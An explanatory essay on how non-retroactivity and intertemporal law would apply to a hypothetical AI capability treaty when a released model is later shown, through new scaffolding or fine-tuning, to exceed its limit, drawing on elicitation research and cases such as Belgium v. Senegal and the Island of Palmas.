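# Non-retroactivity and intertemporal law when an AI model is found over a treaty limit after its release

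## What has to be decided when a released model is later found over a limit?

Non-retroactivity is the rule that a treaty does not bind a state for acts, facts or situations that ended before the treaty entered into force for that state, unless the parties intended otherwise. Intertemporal law is the wider set of rules for deciding which period's law governs an act or a right when the law has changed. Arbitrators developed these wider rules in territorial disputes, which could be brought centuries after the act in question. A treaty limiting AI models' capabilities would raise the same kind of dispute within months.

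Suppose such a treaty forbids the release of models above a stated level of ability. A model passes its tests and its developer releases it. A year later, somebody finds a better way of using the same, unaltered model, and it now does things the limit was meant to keep out of circulation. The question is whether the state that allowed the release was in breach when the model was released, came into breach later, or was never in breach. The answer matters to that state and to the other parties because a state in breach must stop the conduct if it is still going on and repair the injury it caused.

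No binding treaty of this kind appears to have been in force in early December 2026. Any answer therefore applies general international law to a hypothetical treaty, and no court has tested it.

### Capability limits and what a test can show

A capability limit is the level of measured ability above which a treaty forbids an act such as release. Few existing rules take this form. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed jurisdictions that write AI rules but host no frontier developer, including the European Union. The prohibitions it found address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

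Thresholds based on computing power are more familiar. California's Senate Bill 53, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, treats a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders may find that number hard to check, but unlike a capability score, it cannot go up because a user finds a better prompt.

The reason is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Much of it happens in a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The scaffold does not change the weights, the numbers fixed in training that define the model.

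A scaffold can raise a model's score by making repeated attempts at a task. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in twenty. A tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. A user whose scaffold makes fifty independent attempts, and who can recognise a correct answer, will succeed about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50). The gain in practice may be much smaller, because real attempts are rarely independent and many tasks have no easy way to check an answer, but it can be large enough to put a model over a limit.

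A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. Leaving luck aside, a model that scores 31 out of 100 can solve at least 31 of the tasks, and it might solve 50 with different testers, better techniques or more effort.

If a released model is later found over a limit, the possible responses depend on how the developer released it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy them, run them and train them further. Taking down the original download does not remove the copies, so the release is for practical purposes permanent. Users of a hosted model can reach it only through the developer's servers. They can still build scaffolds around it, but the developer can restrict or end the service.

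### States promise, companies build

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A treaty binds each party from the day it enters into force for that party, which may be years after signature and is later for states that join late. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, set two general conditions for a breach. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must fail to conform to an obligation that binds the state at the time.

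Attribution is awkward here because treaties bind states while companies build the models, and a private company's conduct is not, as a rule, the conduct of the state where it has its offices. Drafters can avoid this problem by having each party promise not to *permit* a release. A state would then break its promise by clearing a model it should have stopped, or perhaps just by having no law under which it could stop one.

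Many states would be in that last position. Outside the European Union, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that puts a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. The study did not cover the United States or China. The White House has an accord with six large technology companies, and the two sides met on 3 December 2026 to set dates for it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Because these are undertakings by companies to their own government, another state could not invoke them as a treaty obligation, even if the companies failed to meet them.

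### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

None of the main AI initiatives governments are discussing at the end of 2026 sets a capability limit. The closest is the arrangement the United States and China announced in September, which consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The American statement uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and the date for the next exchange is "by" November 2026 in the American statement and "in" November 2026 in the Chinese one.

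Neither government has made clear what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Discovering that a released model can do far more than its tests showed seems an obvious reason to use it, but the published wording neither includes this case nor rules it out. In mid-November the channel was not yet working. Senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

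The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This part of the dialogue is relevant because a capability limit would need an agreed test. Comparing methods is a plausible first step towards one, but falls far short of it. It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session.

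An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, and these two have no means of verification or enforcement. According to the analysis, arms control for AI is unlikely soon because cheating would be hard to detect, states are unwilling to disclose capabilities, and the pace of innovation makes great powers reluctant to accept constraints. The last reason is close to a political version of the legal problem, since a government that cannot foresee what its companies' models will turn out to do has good reason to hesitate before promising to keep them within limits.

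The day after Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also reached an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

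The understanding could be legally binding even without a document. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it does not affect the legal force of unwritten ones. However, there is no public sign that the two leaders meant to take on a legal obligation. Even if they did, the obligation would concern who decides in military operations, so a model of any ability could comply with it.

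Multilateral talks have moved more slowly. On 21 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human oversight. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. These talks, too, concern a kind of weapon and the human control over it, and do not address a ceiling on what general models can do.

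One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which has been open for states to sign since 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no measured limit on models. Schwab and colleagues treat an agreement on which capabilities to prohibit as still to come. They cite Chatham House, a London policy institute, for the view that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. VOA quotes Trump as declaring the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

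### The running case

With no real capability treaty to work from, an invented one has to do.

The treaty enters into force on 1 January 2028 for all its parties, including State A. It forbids each party to permit the release of a model that can solve 50 or more of 100 agreed tasks. A private developer in State A builds Model M. M solves 31 tasks in the official test, State A permits the release, and the developer publishes the weights on 1 March 2028. On 1 June 2029, researchers run the same weights inside a new scaffold, and M solves 64 tasks.

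M was 19 tasks below the limit when State A cleared it. Fifteen months later it is 14 tasks above the limit, though its weights have not changed. The June 2029 result is the late finding, meaning a result obtained after release that shows the released model can exceed the limit.

The word "able" in the treaty text causes trouble because it has two plausible readings. State A's lawyers would take it to mean able in the official test, since that is the only measure the parties agreed on. A complaining party's lawyers would take it to mean able at all, no matter who elicits the ability or when.

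Four variants each change one fact and leave the rest as it was.

1. *Early release.* The developer released M on 1 November 2027, two months before the treaty entered into force.
2. *Stricter test.* On 1 January 2029 the parties adopted a stricter test procedure, which demands more elicitation than the one M had passed. The limit stayed at 50.
3. *Hosted model.* M runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw it.
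4. *Missed technique.* The technique that gets M to 64 was already public in January 2028, and the official testers did not use it.

Real disputes would probably combine these cases. A hosted model that went online in November 2027 and was still online in 2028 is harder than either the early release or the hosted model alone, because the state would have been allowing the same service before and after the treaty began to bind it.

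### Four things that can change after a release

The phrase "turned out to be over the limit" is too imprecise for a legal analysis of M's June 2029 result. It could mean that the law, the test procedure, the evidence about the model or the techniques available to users had changed, and each of these changes leads to a different legal answer.

The law may change after a release. If the parties amend the treaty in 2029 to lower the limit from 50 to 30, M will be over it because of its old score of 31, although nobody has learned anything new about M. This is the standard case for non-retroactivity and intertemporal law, and the ordinary answer favours State A, because the law of 1 March 2028 governs what it did that day. The early release is also a case of changed law, with the treaty itself as the new law.

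A change in the test procedure, as in the stricter-test variant, is less clear-cut. If the treaty forbade the release of models that *score* 50 or more in the official test, the procedure would be part of the prohibition, and changing the procedure would change the prohibition. M's release would then still be judged by the old test. But the invented treaty forbids the release of models *able to solve* 50 or more. One can argue that the procedure is then only a way to measure that ability, and that improving it leaves the prohibition unchanged. Whether the parties' decision of 1 January 2029 changed the law or only the method of measurement could therefore depend on the treaty's original wording.

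Now suppose an auditor rechecks the records of the official test and finds that a faulty scoring script marked 25 correct answers as wrong, so M had solved 56 tasks, not 31. The law, procedure and techniques have not changed, and only the evidence is new. M was over the limit by the treaty's own measure on the day of release. Finding this in 2029 does not apply the law retroactively, since courts routinely establish past facts from later evidence.

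State A's remaining defence would be that it did not know, and whether that helps depends on the kind of duty it took on. Under an obligation of result, a state must bring about or avoid an outcome, and it is in breach if it fails, whatever care it took. Under a duty of due diligence, it must take the care that could be expected in the circumstances, judged by what it knew or could have known. The missed technique resembles the faulty script because the means of getting 64 out of M were public before the release, so State A would find it hard to argue that it could not have known the result.

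That leaves the techniques available to users. In the base case, the scaffold was built after 1 March 2028, and nobody on that day had the means to get 64 tasks out of M. Schwab and colleagues write that the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models "are established when a model is trained" and that every system built on the model inherits them. If that is right, M was over the limit all along and the scaffold only revealed this. But the scaffold may have supplied part of the ability, in which case it is much less clear that State A permitted the release of anything forbidden. Non-retroactivity does not resolve this, because the law has not changed. The answer depends on whether "able" in the treaty includes an ability that users can reach only with tools nobody had yet made.

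One rough test for a late finding is whether a competent tester could have obtained it with what was available on the day of release. If so, it is evidence about the model as it was then. If not, it is at least partly evidence about techniques. The base case is hard because the result of 1 June 2029 is evidence about both, in proportions that depend on how much of the score of 64 came from M's weights and how much from the software around them.

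## Was the capability already in the model at release?

State A's lawyers would argue that the new scaffold created the ability behind Model M's jump from 31 to 64, while the complaining party's lawyers would argue that it revealed one M already had. The scores fit both descriptions. Choosing between them requires examining what people add to a finished model, because some additions bring in far more from outside the model than others.

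### Three kinds of gain

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort improvements that do not come from a better base model into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain. Most of them work at Google DeepMind.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model is answering. The model reasons for longer, makes more attempts or revises its work, but its weights do not change. Anyone who can run the model can get some of this gain, at a price that rises with the number of extra words the model produces.

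Systems gain comes from what people build on a model after its standard training. It includes tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds, but also fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples. Grouping scaffolds with fine-tuning makes sense for regulators, since outsiders can do both at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. A lawyer would want to separate them, because only fine-tuning produces a modified M.

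Building a good scaffold takes much more skill and trial and error than using somebody else's, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a method spreads freely once people know it. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

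Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. If the operator supplies the data in a prompt, the weights stay the same, but training the model on the data changes them. Only those who hold the asset can get the gain, and in the most important cases they will usually be governments.

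Nobody outside those governments can measure asset gain. Goemans and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Data can therefore matter a great deal, but this is weak evidence of how much any particular secret dataset would improve a model in 2028.

M's new scaffold probably combines inference gain and systems gain, as most successful scaffolds do.

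### More computing with the same weights

The closest published parallels to M are experiments in which researchers found a better way to run a model that was already public.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, worked with three small models from 2024. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and normally draws from those probabilities. Karan and Du instead favoured whole responses that the model was already likely to give, by raising each response's probability to the fourth power. Suppose a model gives the correct response to a problem 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong responses 20 percent of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to one increases the correct response's share to 84 percent.

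The method uses an approximation because nobody can list every possible response. The model writes a block of text. The program then picks a random point in what the model has written so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It keeps one of them, with odds that favour the likelier version. It repeats these steps ten times per block. The procedure uses no further training, extra data or answer key.

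On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sampling method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6 to 74.8 percent. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reached 78.5 percent. The sampling method generated about 8.8 times as much text as an ordinary answer. Most of the improvement was possible just by lowering the model's "temperature", a standard setting, so that it stuck more closely to its most likely next words. That was enough to reach 69.0 percent.

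Three months later, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximated the same target without the repeated rewriting and cut the waiting time more than tenfold. By June 2026, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) had compared another sampling method with seven others on the same three models from 2024. People can keep looking for better ways to run a model for years after its release, even if its weights never change.

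Another technique has the model combine its own attempts. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 write 16 solutions to a problem. They then showed the model random groups of four and asked it to write an improved solution from each group, until it had 16 new ones. After ten rounds, they picked one solution at random as the final answer. For comparison, they used the same number of responses, about 160, for majority voting, which selects the most common answer. The figures below are percentages of problems solved.

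| Test | Ordinary answer | Majority voting | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition maths) | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT-25 (competition maths) | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| Reasoning Gym (games) | 53.9 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 49.6 | – | 56.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

If a treaty had set its limit at 50 percent on AIME-25, this model would have passed an ordinary test and later gone well over the limit, like M. It would also have gone over with majority voting, which researchers had described by 2023. The gains are much smaller on programming and factual questions, so how much a later technique can raise a score depends on which tasks the parties chose.

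This kind of gain is possible even when the weights stay on a server. Venkatraman and colleagues ran the same procedure on Google's Gemini 3 Flash through its public interface and raised its score on the public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, from 37.8 to 59.3 percent. In the hosted-model variant, outsiders could do the same to M as long as the developer keeps the service open.

Their results are also a reason to distrust safety margins. They trained Qwen3-4B with standard reinforcement learning, meant to improve its direct answers. When both models used self-aggregation, the trained model did worse than the original on four of five tests. A new technique may change how models rank under today's test, so M's margin of 19 tasks in 2028 was weaker evidence for State A than it seemed.

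### A few hundred examples

Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, can produce larger gains. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with carefully written solutions. Its score on AIME24, another competition set, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. Training the original model on 100,000 problems from a standard collection lowered its score to 6.5 percent, so the quantity of new material cannot explain the gain.

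Ye and colleagues think that the model had already learned the mathematics in its original training and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge. To test this, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design, but its original training contained poorer mathematical data. It scored only 10.0 percent on AIME24. The same examples produced very different results in the two models, which is good evidence that the starting weights mattered.

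This evidence is not conclusive. Some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, so the examples may have passed on some of that model's skill. The figure of 817 examples also understates the work involved, since the team started from tens of millions of problems and used several other models to filter them.

Few users could repeat this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and place full fine-tuning within reach of professional teams. They add that one such team can publish its modified model for ordinary users to download, so few users would need to repeat the work. After an open-weight release, the skill and resources a technique requires mainly determine who will use it first.

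### One model with two scores on the same day

The problem can arise without a later technique. Suppose two teams test the same model on the same day. The model scores 60 percent with the first team's scaffold, a standard one that works with any company's models, and 90 percent with the second team's, which the developer designed specifically for this model.

Both figures would be valid. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies, while the other gives a closer estimate of what the model can do with tools designed for it. If a treaty set its limit at 80 percent and did not specify a scaffold, the model would be under the limit with one scaffold and over it with the other, even though the model, the law and the date were the same. Much of the dispute in M's case is about what the parties agreed to measure, although the delay makes it look like a dispute about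 time.

### Revealed or created?

On what can be called the weights view, capability belongs to the weights, and a technique only reveals it. Schwab and colleagues take a version of this view when they claim that training establishes a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities. On the combination view, capability belongs to the weights together with a technique, so someone who invents a technique can create a new capability.

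The sampling experiments support the weights view. Karan and Du's method adds no mathematical knowledge. It can only make the model's likelier responses more likely still. If the model in the earlier example had given a wrong response 40 percent of the time and the correct one 20 percent, the same procedure would have cut the correct share to about 5 percent. Karan and Du also found that the untreated model, given enough attempts per problem, solved about as many problems as their method did. Similarly, in Venkatraman and colleagues' mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16 stayed roughly constant from round to round, while more and more of the 16 became correct. The technique seems mainly to have spread solutions that the model had already found.

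But a correct answer somewhere among many attempts is weak evidence of capability by itself. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that cannot do mathematics and only guesses at random would hit the right one at least once in a thousand attempts about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). The more important test is whether something can pick out the right answer without being told which it is. Self-aggregation does this with the model's own judgement, which supports the weights view. If a scaffold used an outside checker instead, the checker would account for part of the result.

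The weights view also needs a limit on what a technique may supply. A scaffold that contained the answers to all 100 of the treaty's tasks would give any model a perfect score without revealing a capability of the model.

The combination view handles that case easily, but it has trouble with the official test. M's score of 31, like any score, came from combining the weights with a particular prompt, number of attempts and time limit. If a capability exists only with a technique that someone has used, a tester who chooses a poor prompt makes the model less capable, and a government that wants a model cleared has a reason to hire such a tester. To avoid this result, the combination view has to count techniques that the testers could have used but did not, and it then needs a rule for which ones.

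#### A better prompt

Suppose the researchers of June 2029 had got M to 64 by rewording the instructions. The weights view seems clearly right in this case. The new prompt would add almost nothing except a clearer request, so it would be wrong to call the result a new capability.

Prompts can contain much more than a request, though. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model of that name, found that the quality and length of the worked examples in a prompt could change reasoning scores substantially. Longer examples generally helped on MATH-500, though not equally for every model. On harder problems, examples could hurt by limiting how long the model reasoned, so the testers left them out and let the model make many independent attempts. These results don't show that worked examples teach a model mathematics. But a prompt can also contain an entire technical manual, and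 a model that succeeds only after reading one has received real help.

#### Light fine-tuning

If the researchers had instead trained M on 800 examples, State A could also argue that the fine-tuned model is a different model because it has different weights. Somebody else made that model, and State A never cleared it. This argument fits the treaty's literal wording but fits the treaty's purpose less well, because State A permitted the publication of weights that others could turn into a forbidden model with modest effort.

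Tse and colleagues would count the fine-tuned result. Their framework, which comes from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves as released. This standard is for managing risk before a release, so it does not show that the ability was in the weights. However, Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, was willing to endorse such a test.

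There may be a way to measure how much the training adds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. They note that the two cases can look identical beforehand, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same test score. Their measure follows the model through its training examples and records, just before the model learns from each one, how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. An answer the model expected takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. From this total they subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

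EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer yᵢ to question xᵢ with the weights θᵢ₋₁ from just before training on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average number of bits needed for a new example with the final weights θ*. If 800 examples take 2,400 bits in total and each new example takes one bit with the final weights, training has put about 1,600 bits of generally useful information into the weights.

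Eliciting an existing ability should take little information from the examples, because they only have to show the model which ability to use. "What is 2 + 2?" can be a request for the number or for a description of the problem, and one example is enough to show which. Teaching a skill with many separate parts takes examples of each part, and the information the model absorbs per example should rise as it learns to combine them.

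This measure would be useful evidence in a dispute about fine-tuning, but it could not settle one. The parties would have to agree on how many bits are too many. They would also have to agree on a training method, because Donoway and colleagues show that different methods can give different values for the same model and data. The measure does not apply to M's actual scaffold, which involved no training.

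#### A dataset added by a government

Now suppose that the government of State B connects M to a classified list of undisclosed software flaws, and M then solves 33 more tasks, for a total of 64, because those 33 involve breaking into systems with the listed flaws. The combination view fits much better here. M's weights did not contain the list, and it is a stretch to say that M could all along exploit flaws that only State B knew about.

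M still contributed by understanding and using the list. Tse and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss removing hazardous material from training data. They write that nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned, but that the model may still be able to use dangerous information that someone supplies later. Whether M was "able" before State B supplied the list depends on whether the treaty's tasks were meant to test knowledge or the use of knowledge.

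The result would also be hard to prove, because State B could not show that M had reached 64 without giving other parties access to the list, which it would presumably refuse to do. There is less reason to count the result anyway, since a limit on release is meant to keep abilities out of general circulation and this ability is available only to State B.

### What each view means for Model M

On the weights view, M could already solve 64 tasks on 1 March 2028. State A therefore permitted a release that the treaty forbade, and the June 2029 result is later evidence of what M could do that day. Whether State A is excused because it didn't know is a separate question.

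On the combination view, no system that could solve 64 tasks existed on 1 March 2028, so State A did not permit anything forbidden at that time. A complaining party would have to point to something State A did, or continued to do, after the scaffold appeared. That is difficult if the weights are already public and easier if M is still running on its developer's servers.

Both views put M over the limit in the case of the missed technique, because M and the means of getting 64 out of it both existed before the release. They also give the same answer about the faulty scoring script from the previous section. They differ only when the technique is newer than the release, as in the base case. In an awkward case between these, a private company had built the scaffold in February 2028 and kept it secret. The combination existed, but the official testers could not have used it, just as they could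 not have used State B's list.

Researchers could narrow the dispute by running the new scaffold on other models that scored 31 in 2028. If all of them jumped to about 64, the scaffold would probably account for most of M's gain. If they reached only 35, something about M's weights would have to explain why it gained so much more. But in either case, reaching 64 would still require both M and the scaffold, so there is no correct way to divide the 33 extra tasks between them, just as there is no correct way to divide a rectangle's area between its length and its width.

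The late finding is therefore compatible with both views. Lawyers and engineers could agree on every fact about how M reached 64 and still disagree about whether M was "able" to do it in 2028, because they define the word differently. Re-testing released models whenever a new technique appears, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, would produce more late findings but would not settle whether those models had the capability at release.

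Their account of how developers frame the question is more helpful here. They write that developers are moving from asking what a model can do to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it over a given period. A treaty could define "able" in the same way, and whether M was over the limit would then depend on the budget and period the parties chose. The scaffold appeared fifteen months after the release. Assuming it was within the budget, M would have been over the limit if the definition covered the two years after release, but not if it covered only one.

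## Which law governs the release: the law of that day or the law of today?

However the parties define "able", State A can object that it permitted Model M's release in March 2028, that the accusation rests on a result from June 2029, and that a state should not have to answer for its past under later standards. Most international lawyers would accept that principle, but the rules that express it protect a state against later law, not against later discoveries.

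### What Article 28 excludes

Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the rule of non-retroactivity. Unless the parties intended otherwise, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to acts or facts that occurred, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that party. *Article 28 Non-retroactivity of treaties*, a chapter in a commentary on the Convention, lists this as one of four limits on any treaty, along with limits on the states it binds, the subjects it covers and the territory where it applies.

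An act is something somebody does, such as a ministry's decision to clear a model. A fact can be any event, whoever caused it, such as a model's score in a test. The treaty does not cover acts or facts that took place before it entered into force, even if their consequences last for decades.

A situation is a lasting state of affairs, such as a company's operation of a service under a licence. Article 28 excludes it only if it ended before the treaty entered into force, so a situation that began earlier and is still going on can come under the treaty from that day.

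If State C had joined the invented treaty a year after State A, the treaty would have covered State A's releases during 2028 but not State C's.

The International Court of Justice applied Article 28 in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 until 1990 and then fled to Senegal. The UN Convention against Torture requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to submit the case for prosecution if it does not extradite him. The convention entered into force for Senegal on 26 June 1987, during Habré's rule. Belgium complained that Senegal had neither tried him nor extradited him to Belgium.

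The Court held that Senegal's duty to prosecute did not extend to torture allegedly committed before the Convention against Torture took effect for Senegal. Customary international law already prohibited torture, but nothing in the convention showed that its parties meant the new duty to cover older crimes. The Court still ruled against Senegal, because many of the alleged crimes took place after the convention took effect.

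All of Senegal's inaction came after 1987, when the convention already bound it, but its duty still did not cover the older crimes. A complaining party must therefore show both that the state was bound when it failed to act and that its duty covered the earlier events it failed to act on.

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) reached a different result in *Canada – Term of Patent Protection* (2000), because the obligation had a different object. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has applied to Canada since 1 January 1996, requires patents to last at least 20 years from the date of application. Canada still gave its older patents 17 years from grant. A patent applied for in January 1982 and granted in January 1984 would have expired in January 2001, a year too early.

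Canada argued that granting a patent is an act, that it had granted these patents before 1996, and that the agreement imposed no obligations for earlier acts. The Appellate Body accepted that the grants were past acts but held that the patents still existed, and the agreement expressly covered subject matter that existed and was protected when it began to apply. It also reasoned from Article 28 that if a treaty does not normally apply to situations that have ended, it normally does apply to those that have not. Canada had to extend the older patents whose terms fell short, but nobody held that it had been wrong to grant them for 17 years.

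The duty to prosecute torture concerned acts, while the duty to protect patents for 20 years concerned patents that were still in force. Anyone applying Article 28 to an AI treaty would likewise have to ask whether the treaty regulates the release of a model or something that continues afterward.

Article 28 also does not apply where the treaty or other evidence shows that the parties intended otherwise. In the *Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* case (1924), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a protocol applied to concessions the Ottoman authorities had granted before the protocol existed, because its purpose was to deal with them. The parties to a capability treaty could likewise decide to cover models already in circulation, but the invented treaty has no clause that does so.

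### The obligation must bind the state when it acts

Article 13 of the Articles on State Responsibility similarly provides that an act of a state breaches an international obligation only if the obligation binds the state at the time of the act. Article 13 covers obligations from any source, including custom, whereas Article 28 concerns treaties. In *Mondev v. United States* (2002), an arbitral tribunal treated both articles as stating the same basic principle.

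In the commentary reproduced in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), the International Law Commission describes Article 13 as a guarantee for states against the retrospective application of international law. It illustrates the point with claims from the 1850s. British authorities had seized American ships engaged in the slave trade and freed the people on board. Joshua Bates, who decided the claims, had to establish whether the law of nations prohibited the slave trade at the time of each incident. He held that Britain had violated its duty to respect foreign property in the earlier seizures, but not in the later ones, which took place after the prohibition.

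The decisions on the earlier seizures are repugnant today, and they show that the rule provides certainty whether or not the old law was just. Roberto Ago, who drafted the predecessor of Article 13, was uneasy about this. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1367th meeting* (1976), he proposed an exception for conduct that had since become a duty under a peremptory rule, one that states cannot contract out of. In one of his examples, a state promised weapons to another state, then refused to deliver them because it knew they were for genocide. If it refused before international law prohibited genocide, it broke a valid promise, but Ago doubted that a modern court would order it to pay compensation. The final Article 13 does not include the exception.

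The rule also binds states that would benefit from a later change in the law. In the 1890s, Russia seized American ships that were hunting seals outside its territorial waters. Before the arbitrator decided the claims, Russia and the United States agreed to a convention that permitted such seizures. He still applied the earlier law and, in 1902, ordered Russia to pay compensation.

Suppose the parties to the invented treaty raise the limit from 50 tasks to 70 in 2030 because they now think 50 was too cautious. M's score of 64 would then be lawful for a new release. But if State A had committed a breach in 2028, it would still be responsible for it. Ago rejected an analogy with criminal law, where the accused usually benefits if the law becomes milder before the trial. He argued that a criminal faces society as a whole, while a state in breach normally faces the state it injured, so choosing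 the law most favourable to one state means choosing the law least favourable to the other.

If the limit is lowered, the law of today may differ from one pair of states to another. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Vienna Convention is based, a later treaty does not take away the rights of a state that never joined it. If State B accepted an amendment lowering the limit from 50 to 30 and State A did not, the limit between them would still be 50, even for models released after the amendment.

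The same protection applies if State A and State C agree between themselves to permit models that solve up to 70 tasks, because State A would still be bound by its promise to State B. The Commission considered whether such side agreements should be void when they undermine a treaty in which each party's duties make sense only alongside everyone else's. It mentions disarmament treaties as one example, and a capability limit would probably be another. The Commission decided to treat the problem as one of responsibility, so State A's agreement with State C would be valid, but State A would breach its duty to State B by acting on that agreement.

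Under these rules, a court can apply the law of different dates to different acts in the same dispute. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice considered German war crimes in Italy and the later decisions of Italian courts to hear claims against Germany over them. It judged Germany's conduct by the law of 1943 to 1945 and the Italian courts' conduct by the law at the time of their proceedings. In M's case, a court could similarly apply the law of March 2028 to State A's permission and the law of June 2029 to its response to the late finding. A complaining party would need to say whether it was complaining about the permission or the response.

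### An island in the Celebes Sea

Article 13 comes from a dispute over a small, isolated island about halfway between Mindanao, in the Philippines, and the northernmost islands of the Dutch East Indies. The United States called it Palmas and the Netherlands called it Miangas. A visit in January 1906 by Leonard Wood, the American general who governed the neighbouring province, revealed that both states claimed it. They corresponded about it for almost nineteen years before agreeing to arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928) is the award of the sole arbitrator, the Swiss lawyer Max Huber.

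The United States based its claim to Palmas on the Treaty of Paris of 1898, in which Spain ceded the Philippines to it. Palmas was inside the treaty's boundary line around the archipelago, but Spain could not cede what it did not own, so the United States had to show that the island had been Spanish. It relied mainly on discovery. A Spanish expedition had apparently seen the island in October 1526, but the reports mention no landing and no contact with inhabitants, and Huber found no sign that Spain had administered the island in the centuries that followed.

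The Netherlands claimed to have exercised authority over Palmas since at least 1677, first through the Dutch East India Company, which had made agreements with the princes of the Sangi islands. The Netherlands argued that these agreements placed the princes' territories under Dutch authority and that Palmas belonged to one of the princes.

Both governments accepted that the law on acquiring territory had changed greatly since the sixteenth century. Huber adopted their shared position that "a juridical fact must be appreciated in the light of the law contemporary with ...", which can be called the contemporaneity rule. He therefore had to judge the effect of Spain's discovery by the law of the early sixteenth century.

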